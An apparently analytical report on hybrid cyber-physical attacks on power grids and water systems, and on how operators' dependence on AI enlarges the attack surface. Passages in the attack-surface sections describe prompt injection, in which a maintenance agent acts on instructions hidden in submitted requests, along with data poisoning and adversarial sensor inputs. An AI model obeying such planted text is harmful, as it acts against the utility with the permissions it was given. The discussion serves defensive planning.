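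N-1 planning, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component, covers a line cut by a saboteur just as well as one struck by lightning. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that the practice assumes random and independent failures, and call it "fundamentally inadequate" for coordinated attacks. Their objection seems right about planning for only one failure, since planners have relied on the fact that two unrelated lines will seldom fail in the same 20 minutes by chance.

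They also have a practical reason to stop there. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can build enough spare lines to survive them all, and even simulating them takes a lot of computing.

European rules sort losses into three classes. An "ordinary" loss is one line, one transformer or one generator. An "exceptional" loss is several of these lost through a common cause, such as two lines on the same tower. An "out-of-range" loss is several lost with no common cause. The *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, sets out which losses operators must plan for. They must plan for ordinary losses unless these could never do unacceptable damage. They must plan for exceptional losses if the consequences would be unacceptable, or if location,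 design, operating conditions, weather, or ageing and faulty equipment makes them more likely. Deliberate attack is not among those factors, and operators don't have to plan for out-of-range losses.

A coordinated attack fits this scheme badly. An engineer would treat two lines at opposite ends of a country as independent. If one group brings both down, the failures have a common cause, and the loss is exceptional by the Commission's definition. But ACER lists only technical common causes and puts "loss of two or more independent lines" in the out-of-range class, so an operator who follows the method will probably leave the pair out. The same European regulation also makes each operator keep a separate, confidential security plan for major physical and digital threats, but outsiders can't check how well those plans cover coordinated losses.

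The American position is similar. NERC's *Cyber-Informed Transmission Planning* (2023) says that the grid can withstand the loss of one or two elements at any time, but not of many elements with no electrical link between them. Planners there study the loss of an entire substation or power station, but generally not the loss of several at once.

Regulators have started to close part of this gap by strengthening security rules for the grid's computer systems, though this does not change how much physical damage the power lines can withstand. US rules grade these systems by how much harm the loss of each could do, and most are graded "low impact", which carries lighter security requirements. The American Public Power Association (2025) and other utility groups accepted that the main risk from low-impact systems is a coordinated attack across many of them. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory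 Commission (FERC) approved tighter rules for that reason. Two members of the public complained that the new standard makes utilities detect intruders without making them respond. In *Order No. 918* (2026), FERC declined to add response requirements and pointed out that utilities must already have incident response plans.

### When the control room can't see the damage

The county with three lines passed the N-1 test only because its operators had 20 minutes to start the generator and did so. Suppose someone cuts one line while a digital attack keeps the control-room screen showing 45 MW on each of the three. The operators see no change, so they don't start the generator. After 20 minutes, one of the two remaining lines overheats and its protection disconnects it. The last line then has to carry all 135 MW, and the county loses power.

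The operators would have coped with the cut line alone, and the false readings about three healthy lines would have hurt nobody by themselves. *Power Grid State Estimation under General Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2020) describes the digital attack as a "blindfold" that makes the physical attack more damaging.

When readings are lost, operators know they have a problem and can phone the substation, send a crew, or run the grid more cautiously until they know more. All of that takes time, and a crew may need an hour to drive to a line that can last only 20 minutes. But when readings are false, operators have no reason to start looking. Under European law, a grid enters the official emergency state once its monitoring tools have been unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is fine. A tool that displays wrong numbers still appears to be available, so false data could continue for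 much longer without triggering that rule.

Engineers can sometimes infer what is happening in the part of a grid they can't see, because power flows obey physical laws and readings from the healthy part carry information about the rest. Earlier methods assumed either that the grid stayed in one piece after the attack or that the control centre knew how much power each separated piece was generating and using. Both assumptions are doubtful after serious damage. The 2020 paper tries to estimate which lines are still in service without either assumption, but how much its method can infer will depend on how many measurements survive.

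### Failures that pass between networks

A power grid needs its communications network for control, and the communications network needs electricity, so damage to either can spread to the other and back again. The standard example is the blackout that covered Italy on 28 September 2003, which *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) explains by this mutual dependence. According to *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013), faults in the grid cut power to some communications switches, and some substations then lost their control signals and failed too.

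*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this idea mathematically. The model has two networks with randomly placed links, and every node depends on a partner in the other network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners fail too. Both networks break into fragments, and any node cut off from the main body of its network also fails, along with its partner. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

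The coupled pair is far more fragile than either network alone. If each node has four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair also collapses suddenly, with its working core dropping from about 31% of the nodes to almost none at the tipping point, whereas a single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing.

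This model has no electricity in it, and that matters a great deal. In the model, failures spread to neighbours. In a real grid, the current from a failed line moves onto parallel lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, put the physics back in. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, knocked out 5% of them at random, and varied how much of the grid had a link to a communications network. They tried three versions:

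- Communications keep working when the power fails, as they would with good batteries.
- Communications may fail at places that have lost power.
- A communications failure immediately shuts down the generators and customers at that point.

In the first two versions, more coupling made the grid sturdier because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce the load on them before they failed. Coupling did harm only in the third version, which Korkali and colleagues call unrealistic because engineers design real systems to avoid it. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) agree in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* that a model must include power flows. They also devised a control policy that redistributes power after a failure so that the communications equipment stays on and no line overloads. The policy came close to the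 best possible result in many of their scenarios.

For ordinary accidents, Korkali and colleagues have the better argument. But they modelled only random failures, and their communications network never carried a false message. In their model, coupling helps only because the control centre can see the state of the grid and act on it. A digital attack that disables the network removes that help just when the physical damage makes it necessary, leaving the grid roughly as badly off as it would have been without coupling. An attack that sends false readings or commands could leave it worse off than that, but they didn't test this. The backup batteries they recommend keep communications going through a power cut but don't prevent false messages.

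### Why an attacker might not bother

A combined attack can therefore do more harm than its parts, but there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will find one worth the effort.

Coordinating an attack is difficult. In the NERC review behind the new low-impact rules, experts ranked ways of attacking many small sites together by ease, impact and likelihood. They rated remote access and malicious software as high risk. They rated simultaneous physical access at several sites as low risk, because it takes several people in several places working to one plan. They also gave a low rating to falsifying data to hide something or mislead. NERC thinks it unlikely that an attacker could use a different weakness at each of many sites and hit them all at the same moment. It worries more about one weakness that many sites share, such as a flaw in a widely used product. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues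 criticize N-1, but they cap the attacker's total strength in their own simulation to represent the practical limits on coordination.

The two halves of a combined attack are hard to time, and a plan that needs both is less likely to succeed than either half alone. If each half independently has a 60% chance of success, the plan has a 36% chance. This matters less when the physical half would do damage anyway and the digital half only makes it worse.

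The digital half also takes preparation, and defenders may notice. Snell and Rivers (2015), in *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments*, add this to the formula:

total effectiveness = 1 − (chance that the preparation goes unnoticed × chance that the weakened defences then fail)

At Hillmere's waterworks, the attack on the fence sensor left intruders with a 42% chance of success. If staff have a 50% chance of detecting the digital preparation and preventing the attack, the site's overall chance of stopping the intruders is 1 − (0.5 × 0.42), or 79%. This is the same as before the sensor was attacked, so the digital part would have gained the attackers nothing. The 50% figure is invented, and real sites may do much worse, as the hackers' long stay in the victim's network before Ukraine's October 2022 outage suggests. Snell and Rivers warn that the times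 and probabilities in a combined attack may be ambiguous.

A physical attack alone is often enough to cause serious harm, without a cyberattack to disrupt control-room monitoring. In December 2022, apparent attacks on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left more than 33,000 customers without power, and RTO Insider reported that the utility thought repairs might last from the weekend until Thursday. That month, FERC responded to a rise in reported physical attacks by ordering a study of whether the substation security standard covered the right sites. NERC (2025) was still redrafting the standard almost three years later. Digital attacks on the North American grid appear rarer. According to RTO Insider, NERC received one report of a qualifying cyber incident in 2025, though that count excludes incidents that utilities missed or that fell below the reporting threshold.

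Moore County also suggests why an attacker might still combine digital and physical methods. The purely digital attack on Ukraine in 2015 cut off roughly seven times as many customers as the damage to substations in North Carolina, but for only several hours rather than days. Two incidents on very different grids are thin evidence, but they fit engineers' expectation that digital action can reach many places at once and that physical damage takes longer to repair.

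## What it means to depend on AI, and how that enlarges the attack surface

A service can use AI for years without depending on it. AI dependence is the condition in which operators can't keep a service safe, or running for long, once its AI disappears or goes wrong. A simple test separates use from dependence. Imagine first that the AI vanishes, then that it stays on and gives wrong answers without anyone noticing. In each case, compare the time until harm with the time until people or simpler controls take over:

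time until takeover = time to notice + time to take control

A service depends on AI, rather than just using it, if an AI failure would cause harm before staff could take over. Staff notice a blank screen within seconds, but they can go weeks without questioning wrong numbers that look plausible.

### Three AI systems at Hillmere

Suppose Hillmere's waterworks buys three AI systems. An adviser measures a pump's vibration and warns of worn bearings. A scheduler picks the tank's set point for each hour of the next day so that the town pumps when electricity is cheap. A learned controller replaces the one-line formula and moves the inlet valve itself. The times below are invented.

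| System | The AI disappears | The AI is wrong and nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A worn bearing stops the pump after six weeks. Monthly inspections find it first. | The same, if the inspections continue. If Hillmere has dropped them, the pump stops. |
| Scheduler | The town runs short after eight hours. Staff load the old timetable within one. | The tank starts the morning too low and would be empty in five hours. A low-level alarm sounds after three, and an operator needs one more to correct the plan. |
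| Controller | The tank would overflow after two hours. The PLC returns to the old formula within a second. | The valve stays open at night and the tank would overflow after two hours. A high-level alarm sounds after one, and the person on call arrives 45 minutes later. |

The adviser looks like the safest of the three, but Hillmere can come to depend on it just by cancelling inspections, without anyone changing the software. The controller easily passes the test of what happens if it disappears, because the old formula is still in the PLC, but it passes the test of what happens if it is wrong by only 15 minutes. If the mistake came from a stuck level sensor that the alarm also uses, the alarm never sounds, and only the separate switch near the rim prevents an overflow.

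Other processes leave far less time to respond than a water tank does. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator can shut down a process if there are several minutes to work out what is happening, but a process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, they should not build the process.

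Good control can also lengthen the time it takes to notice a failure. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is past correcting. Hillmere's old formula is too crude to hide a failure well. Suppose a main cracks and leaks as much water as 20 percentage points of valve opening let in. The formula opens the valve from 50% to 70% only once the level has dropped to 3.5 metres, so the tank settles half a metre low and an operator can see that something is wrong. A learned controller that holds the level at exactly four metres, as many conventional controllers also would, opens the valve to 70% without letting the tank settle lower, so the leak appears only in the valve position. If nobody watches that, the first visible sign is the level starting to drop when the valve is fully open and can't let in any more water. Bainbridge wanted automatic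 systems to monitor for unusual corrections like this and to "fail obviously".

### Whether people can still take over

How long it takes to assume control depends on how practised the operator is. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may be a beginner again. Automation also makes the operator's job harder, because people usually take over when something is already wrong. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

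Even a skilled person needs time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At Hillmere, the person on call reaches the tank 15 minutes before it would overflow. If they need 20 minutes to work out what the valve has been doing, the tank will overflow even though they are there.

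Having someone watch the AI all night won't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. So plants need automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm has stopped working.

More than 40 years later, CISA and its partners repeat much of this in their 2025 guidance on AI. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and may miss safety problems that it misses. They advise training staff to check the AI's output against another source, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

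Few studies have directly measured how much skill people lose when they use AI, and two of them come from medicine. Both concern software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without the AI was 22.4%. The study didn't assign patients at random, so a change in season or patient mix might explain some of the drop.

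Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither they nor the more experienced doctors showed a clear gain or loss after it was removed.

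The Norwegian study is the better test of how working with AI affects an individual doctor, since it compared each doctor with themselves. It is a good reason not to assume that a period of working with AI ruins a skill. But these doctors kept handling the instrument and watching the screen throughout. An operator at an automated plant might not touch the controls for months, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if managers reject that idea. But operators can't use a simulator to practise for a fault that nobody has thought of. And the plants that need manual intervention least often may have to spend the most on training for it, since their operators get no practice at work.

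### Dependence on other people's computers

An operator can apply the test only to AI it knows about. Suppose Hillmere buys a leak-detection service that uses an AI model running in a third company's data centre, and the contract doesn't mention the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask vendors where their models run, whether the product works on site without a constant connection, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

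A vendor can also go out of business. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, expects a market correction at some point and asks operators what they would do if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants, so he stands to gain if readers are worried. He also reports that boards and investors are pushing companies to adopt AI, which shortens testing and leaves less time to examine new vendors.

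In early March 2026, Iran retaliated for US and Israeli air strikes with drones that hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed "regional IT disruption" for the loss of its app and didn't mention AWS. Customers could not have learned from that notice that the bank relied on another company's data centres.

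To prepare for failures, AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another, so that other data centres can take over when one fails. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption in the first days as localised and limited. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology whom Chan interviewed, warned that losing several sites in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

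*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Zones a short drive apart protect well against a fire in one building, but a single war can damage them all. Hillmere's two safeguards had the same weakness, and the engineer multiplied their probabilities even though they were not independent.

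The strikes were physical-to-cyber attacks, and they show that a remote system can become unavailable for half a year. The reported victims were mostly commercial services, so the strikes don't show what happens when a hospital or a power grid depends on such a system. The dependence test should also cover how long the fallback can last. Hillmere's staff could do the scheduler's job by hand for a weekend, but they would need more staff to do it for six months. If the trained model and the old readings existed only in the lost zone, the vendor would also have to start again.

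Operators may also have to cut the connection themselves. In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners published a guide to isolating vital OT from other networks during an attack or a period of high threat. The guide is part of CI Fortify, a programme under which CISA tells operators to assume that their internet, vendors and service providers "will be unreliable" in a conflict (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). The aim is to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or even months, according to SecurityWeek.

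Isolating a plant's network keeps intruders out but also cuts off any AI that runs elsewhere, so a plant that depends on remote AI can't use this defence without causing the harm that isolation is meant to prevent. Moving the AI onto a computer inside the plant helps, but may not be enough. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from an information-sharing group for water utilities, lists office services that operational technology (OT) often relies on without anyone realising, such as shared login systems, clocks and backups. A local model that needs the office network to log its users in would also stop working when the plant is isolated.

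### Where an attacker can influence the AI

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it. Hillmere's formula has a small one, made up of the level sensor, the set point, the PLC's program and the links between them. AI adds points and changes some of the existing ones.

| Point of influence | What can go wrong | What differs from the one-line formula |
|---|---|---|
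| Training data | Corrupted examples teach the model a wrong pattern | The formula has no training data |
| The model and its updates | Someone alters the model, perhaps at the vendor | An engineer can spot a changed formula by reading it, but not a changed model |
| Sensor inputs | False or unusual readings produce a wrong output | The model may use many more sensors, and nobody can fully predict its response |
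| Text | A language model treats words in a document as an instruction | The formula takes no text |
| Computing and networks | The AI stops, or answers too late | The formula runs in a small computer beside the tank |
| Operators' trust | Staff follow bad advice, or ignore good advice after too many false alarms | Ordinary alarms have this problem too, but AI advises on more decisions |

CISA and its partners describe deliberate versions of several of these: data poisoning (training data), adversarial inputs (usually sensor readings or images) and prompt injection (text). They also describe a risk that exists before the model makes any predictions. To train it, a company has to gather its operating data in one place, and a thief who copies that data learns how the plant works.

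Trust differs from the rest because an attacker can damage it without touching the AI. If Hillmere's staff have learned to ignore the adviser, a correct warning about a bearing is useless.

### The surroundings become an input

Anyone who can stand in the right spot can influence a sensor's data without logging in, because a camera passes on whatever is in front of it and a microphone picks up any nearby noise. Most computer security is designed for data that enters where someone can check a password. Encryption can prove that a picture came from Hillmere's camera and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the scene was genuine.

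A vandal could already falsify the level sensor's reading by wedging the float at 3.5 metres. AI makes the problem bigger in two ways. First, it makes cameras and microphones useful for running a plant, and these pick up far more of their surroundings than a float in a tank does. Second, the effect of a change in those surroundings is harder to predict with an AI model than with the formula. Mud on the lens, a new shadow or a spider's web might each change an image model's output.

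Attackers can also target a language model through the text it reads. If Hillmere uses an AI agent to sort maintenance requests, anyone who can submit a request can give the agent text to process. An agent that fails to distinguish the information in a request from instructions may act on what an attacker wrote. The damage depends on what Hillmere allows the agent to do.

For a hybrid attack, this means an attacker near a site may be able to affect its computers without getting through a locked door. Such an attack wouldn't necessarily be easy, since the attacker would still need to know how the model responds.

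### Does AI make a service easier to attack?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. AI adds points at which someone can influence the service.
2. Attackers can reach some of those points.
3. What they do there can cause harm before anyone stops it.
4. The AI doesn't prevent at least as much harm as it makes possible.

The new points of attack alone enlarge the attack surface, by definition, and the table above makes their existence hard to deny. Whether the service is in more danger depends on the other three premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

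Most intruders don't need to attack the AI, because they can exploit simpler weaknesses. Lee reports that hostile groups are already inside industrial networks whose owners aren't watching for them, and that several have been studying how the control loops work. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 used the companies' ordinary control systems. A utility with a weak remote-access password should fix that before securing its training data.

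This is right as a guide to priorities, but it is less reassuring than it seems. An intruder who gets in through a weak password can then reach the AI from inside and hide a change in the model, where it is hard to find because nobody can read a model. Simple attacks can also exploit dependence on AI directly. The drones in the Gulf knocked out any AI that ran only in the lost zone, without any sophisticated attack on software.

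Engineers have a strong answer to the claim about harm, because hardwired limits cap what any controller can do. The switch near Hillmere's rim closes the second valve at the same height whether the commands come from a formula, a trained model or an intruder. A plant with good limits can survive a very bad model. This is probably the best reason to think AI in control loops will cause fewer disasters than its critics expect.

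A limit only stops the harm it was designed for. Hillmere's switch prevents an overflow, but it does nothing if the controller leaves the tank nearly empty on the night of a fire. In many plants the safe state is a shutdown, so an attacker who wants an outage may only need to trigger the limit. The AI must also be unable to change the limit. CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell devices whose AI can help engineer and modify how a plant is controlled. They also write that as plants gain experience, their software safety thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection. That may catch subtler faults, but if the detector is a trained model, nobody can read its limit the way they can read a fixed value. The improvement in detection would not justify removing the hardwired switch as well.

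Finally, AI can help defenders by detecting attacks that people would miss. With invented numbers, suppose ten intruders get into Hillmere's network over ten years and the staff catch half of them, so five do harm. An AI detector that catches 80% would leave two. But suppose the detector has its own connection to its vendor and never detects intruders who come in that way. If one extra intruder gets in through that connection over the ten years, three do harm instead of five, and the detector is clearly worth having. If three get in, five do harm, the same number as without the detector.

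Figures for this comparison are scarce. Lee writes that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Those numbers come from a company that sells monitoring, and they cover monitoring with or without AI. Companies that pay for monitoring may also be better run in other ways. Still, a detector that only receives copies of the plant's data and cannot send commands back plausibly prevents more harm than it causes.

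However, a good detector does not justify a learned valve controller. The two have different attack surfaces, and a company can buy one without the other. The case against AI is strongest for a system that fails the dependence test, because an attacker only needs to stop the AI or keep its output wrong for long enough. It is weakest for a detector or adviser whose loss changes little.

### The attacker's AI and the operator's AI

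Attackers also use AI, for example to write attack scripts, and people often discuss this together with the risks above. CISA and its partners do so when they predict that "AI-enabled attacks" on existing IT and OT will increase as more AI systems come into use. But the two problems are separate, because a plant that depends on AI can lose it in a physical break-in by someone who uses no AI.

The two problems need different defences. Hillmere needs protections such as good passwords, separated networks and quick repairs against an attacker who uses AI, just as it would against any fast and capable intruder. To protect its own AI, it has to secure the training data and updates, and keep a fallback that people can still run. Both problems affect the result of the dependence test. If AI lets an attacker move faster, harm comes sooner, and Hillmere's 15-minute margin could disappear even though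 nothing at the waterworks has changed.

An attacker can also use the operator's own AI. If Hillmere's maintenance agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a request, it acts with the permissions Hillmere gave it. The attacker needs no AI of their own, and the network records would show an authorised system doing its normal work. This is one reason CISA and its partners want the records to distinguish AI systems from ordinary users and machines.

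In the Gulf, military and civilian computing were hard to separate. Kahn writes that several news organisations reported the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran, and that the military runs it on AWS. Iran's Fars News Agency then said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military. AWS declined to comment, and it is not known whether the data-centre strikes affected any military computing. The banks that lost their services had no part in the war, but they used the same cloud provider as the US military.

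## Energy: grid monitoring, forecasting and new electrical loads

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to match what customers use from second to second. Operators manage this by forecasting demand, deciding how much each generator should produce (called dispatch), monitoring the lines, and responding to failures. AI can help with each of these jobs, but mistakes are far more serious in some than in others.

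Forecasting is the most established use of AI in the power grid. A model learns from past weather and demand, then predicts how much power customers will use tomorrow and how much wind and solar farms will supply. Suppose it predicts that the county around Hillmere will need 135 MW at six in the evening, but the county needs 142 MW. The operators make up the other 7 MW from reserve generators, which they already kept before AI because forecasts were often slightly wrong. The error costs some money, but nobody loses power. The county would depend on the model only if the operators cut their reserve so far that one bad forecast could use it up.

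Models can also use voltages from across the grid to detect outages and identify which line has failed, and they can advise on dispatch. Direct control of small generators leaves the least room for error. A grid may have hundreds of solar plants, wind farms and batteries, too many for a person to adjust one at a time, so nobody checks each setting before the model sends it.

It is hard to establish how many grids use AI for anything beyond forecasting, and the 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners gives no counts. *AdaptoNet* calls security tools based on machine learning "newly developed" and contrasts them with conventional programs that calculate the state of a grid from physical laws. The detectors and emergency controllers described below come from research on simulated grids. Control rooms might one day use such tools, but this research isn't evidence that any rely on them now.

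The gains from smarter dispatch can also be tiny. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026) added an attack detector's mistakes to the dispatch calculation, so that generators for which it made many mistakes counted as more expensive to run. With the best settings they found, the calculated cost fell by 0.2% on one dataset and 0.07% on another. Part of that cost was a penalty the researchers had chosen, so the reduction isn't all money saved.

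### A detector that loses its data along with the line

The *AdaptoNet* experiment, from August 2026, tested how an outage detector performs when a line fails and the measurements around it disappear at the same time. The researchers used four standard test grids with 30, 39, 57 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They took hourly demand patterns based on real US data, removed one line at a time in a simulator, and calculated the resulting voltages. The detector was a neural network that read the voltage at every bus and reported the status of every line.

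The attack blocked every measurement from a bus and its nearest neighbours, about 10% of the grid, then disabled one line inside that region. The neural network needs a number in every input position, so zeros replaced the missing measurements.

They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the detector's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real outages it reports):

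F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that correctly flags 50 of 100 outages and raises no false alarms has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Its F1 score is 67%, lower than the plain average of 75%, because the formula gives more weight to the lower measure. Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If one line is out on a grid with 186 lines, a detector that reports every line as healthy is about 99.5% accurate but misses the only outage.

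The detector scored between 89% and 99% on the four grids when it had all its measurements. Under the attack, it scored below 12% on every grid and 0.6% on the largest.

Filling in missing readings with zeros probably caused much of this collapse. Dead equipment would also read zero volts, and the network could not distinguish that from a reading that never arrived. *AdaptoNet* calls the zero-filling a "strawman", so a carefully built product should collapse less severely.

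The researchers then built a detector in two parts. They trained one part on complete data and froze it, so that later training could not disturb what it had learned about the grid. The other part received the measurements together with a list marking which ones were missing, and practised on simulated attacks. A final step combined the two outputs. The scores recovered to between 81% and 93%:

| Test grid | Lines | F1 with 10% of buses blocked | F1 with 20% of buses blocked |
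|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 41 | 87% | 85% |
| 39 buses | 46 | 88% | 87% |
| 57 buses | 80 | 88% | 85% |
| 118 buses | 186 | 93% | 81% |

The detector scored lowest on the largest grid with 20% of its buses blocked, mainly because of false alarms. It still reported 93% of the outages there, but about one in four alarms was wrong. Most operators would accept that many false alarms if the alternative were missing a failed line.

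### Why the data change at the worst moment

The collapse is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Grids routinely lose measurements, and programs that fill the gaps work well when the gaps are scattered. If four random buses on a 39-bus grid stop reporting, most of them still have neighbours whose readings limit what the missing values could be. In the simulated attack, the buses that stop reporting are next to one another and next to the broken line, so the lost readings are the ones that would show the outage most clearly. A storm that brings down a power line and a communications mast together could cause the same pattern of missing data without an attacker.

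Testing an outage detector on ordinary days won't show how it performs when local data is missing. Suppose a detector reports 95% of outages when it has all its data, but only 10% when it receives no data from the area around the line. If data is missing in this way in one outage out of 100, the detector still reports about 94% of outages overall, and a utility that sees only this figure has no reason to suspect a problem.

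*AdaptoNet*'s recovery depends on some generous assumptions. The researchers assumed that the affected region is known, arguing that operators can see which reports have stopped arriving. This is reasonable for blocked measurements but doesn't help with false ones, which the paper leaves for later work. The researchers also trained a separate adaptive part for each region, using only outages inside that region, and tuned the alarm threshold for each one. They acknowledge that a real control room would need one cautious threshold for all regions, so their scores are an upper bound. A real storm might also black out an area that matches none of the prepared regions.

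All the measurements came from a simulator, and the researchers excluded lines whose removal kept it from reaching a solution, including 25 of the 80 lines on the 57-bus grid. They argue that failures this severe would be obvious anyway from the grid's layout. That is plausible, but the detector remains untested on some of the worst outages. In one region of the 39-bus grid, neighbouring lines produced such similar symptoms that the F1 score was only about 52%, though an operator could still send a crew to the right area.

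The comparison is also uneven. The ordinary detector received zeros in place of missing data and had no training on attacks, while the new one received a list of the missing data and was trained on attacks. The paper doesn't test a simple network with the same two advantages, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from the two-part design. Marking missing data as missing is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and a utility can ask for it whichever model it buys.

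### Learned emergency responses

Once operators know about a failure, they may have only seconds or minutes to contain it. One standard measure is load shedding, or cutting off some customers to keep the power on for everyone else. Utilities usually decide in advance which customers to cut.

Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, studied attacks that make voltage swings grow instead of fading. On a simulated 14-bus grid, disconnecting the same customers stopped one such attack but worsened another, so no fixed list of customers to disconnect could have worked for both. They trained a model on ten seconds of readings to predict, for each group of customers, whether disconnecting them would stabilize the grid.

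The model scored an overall F1 of 0.92 on 2,561 test cases. That score makes the model look better than it is, because a model that always advised against cutting would have been right in 77% of the cases. The cut would have steadied the grid in 599 cases, and the model found 68% of them. When it recommended a cut, it was right 95% of the time.

Tackett and colleagues deliberately made the model cautious because overlooking a good option is usually less dangerous than choosing a bad one. This is sensible as long as there are several good options. If only one cut would save the grid, a model with this recall would miss it about a third of the time. The tests used cuts made exactly ten seconds after the attack began, and the researchers discarded simulations that broke down or ended too early to judge, which may have removed some of the most severe cases. All the researchers are affiliated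 with the company that makes the simulator.

They leave open whether a person or another program should act on the advice. A person might catch the one recommendation in 20 that is wrong but would need time to check, while a program could act immediately but would also carry out the wrong recommendations.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues, who criticised the N-1 rule, developed a faster response that uses batteries. One program searches for the most damaging combination of attacks on generators. A second learns by trial and error in simulation how to charge and discharge the batteries so that voltages and line loads return to safe limits. After training, the second program can calculate a response in 0.21 milliseconds.

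This figure covers only the calculation. The program must also receive measurements and send commands to the batteries over a network that an attack may have damaged. The simulated attacks hit only generators with batteries beside them, so the batteries were always where they were needed. The program can also respond only to attacks it can observe. *AdaptoNet* shows the risk of assuming that it will observe them, because the ordinary detector in its experiment could also produce answers in milliseconds, but those answers were worthless without the right data. A fast learned response therefore needs a way to detect when its data are missing and a simple rule to follow when they are.

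### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control and communications equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The attackers also tried to wipe data at a manufacturing company and at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt at the heat plant, and customers did not lose heating.

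A senior Polish minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska reports that the attackers had enough access to interrupt production at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. Both statements can be true, since a grid can stay stable while many customers lose power. Losing the same farms could affect the grid more on a windy day with low demand, when they supply a larger share of the country's power.

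In August 2026 the agency disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short and the heating never failed. Maintenance was under way over the Christmas period, and staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The Record reports that they notified the authorities only for information, and it took investigators more than three months to establish that this was an attack.

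That delay matters for AI as well as for investigators, because detectors learn from records of past events. For months, a model trained on the record of this event would have learned to treat a deliberate shutdown as a contractor's error.

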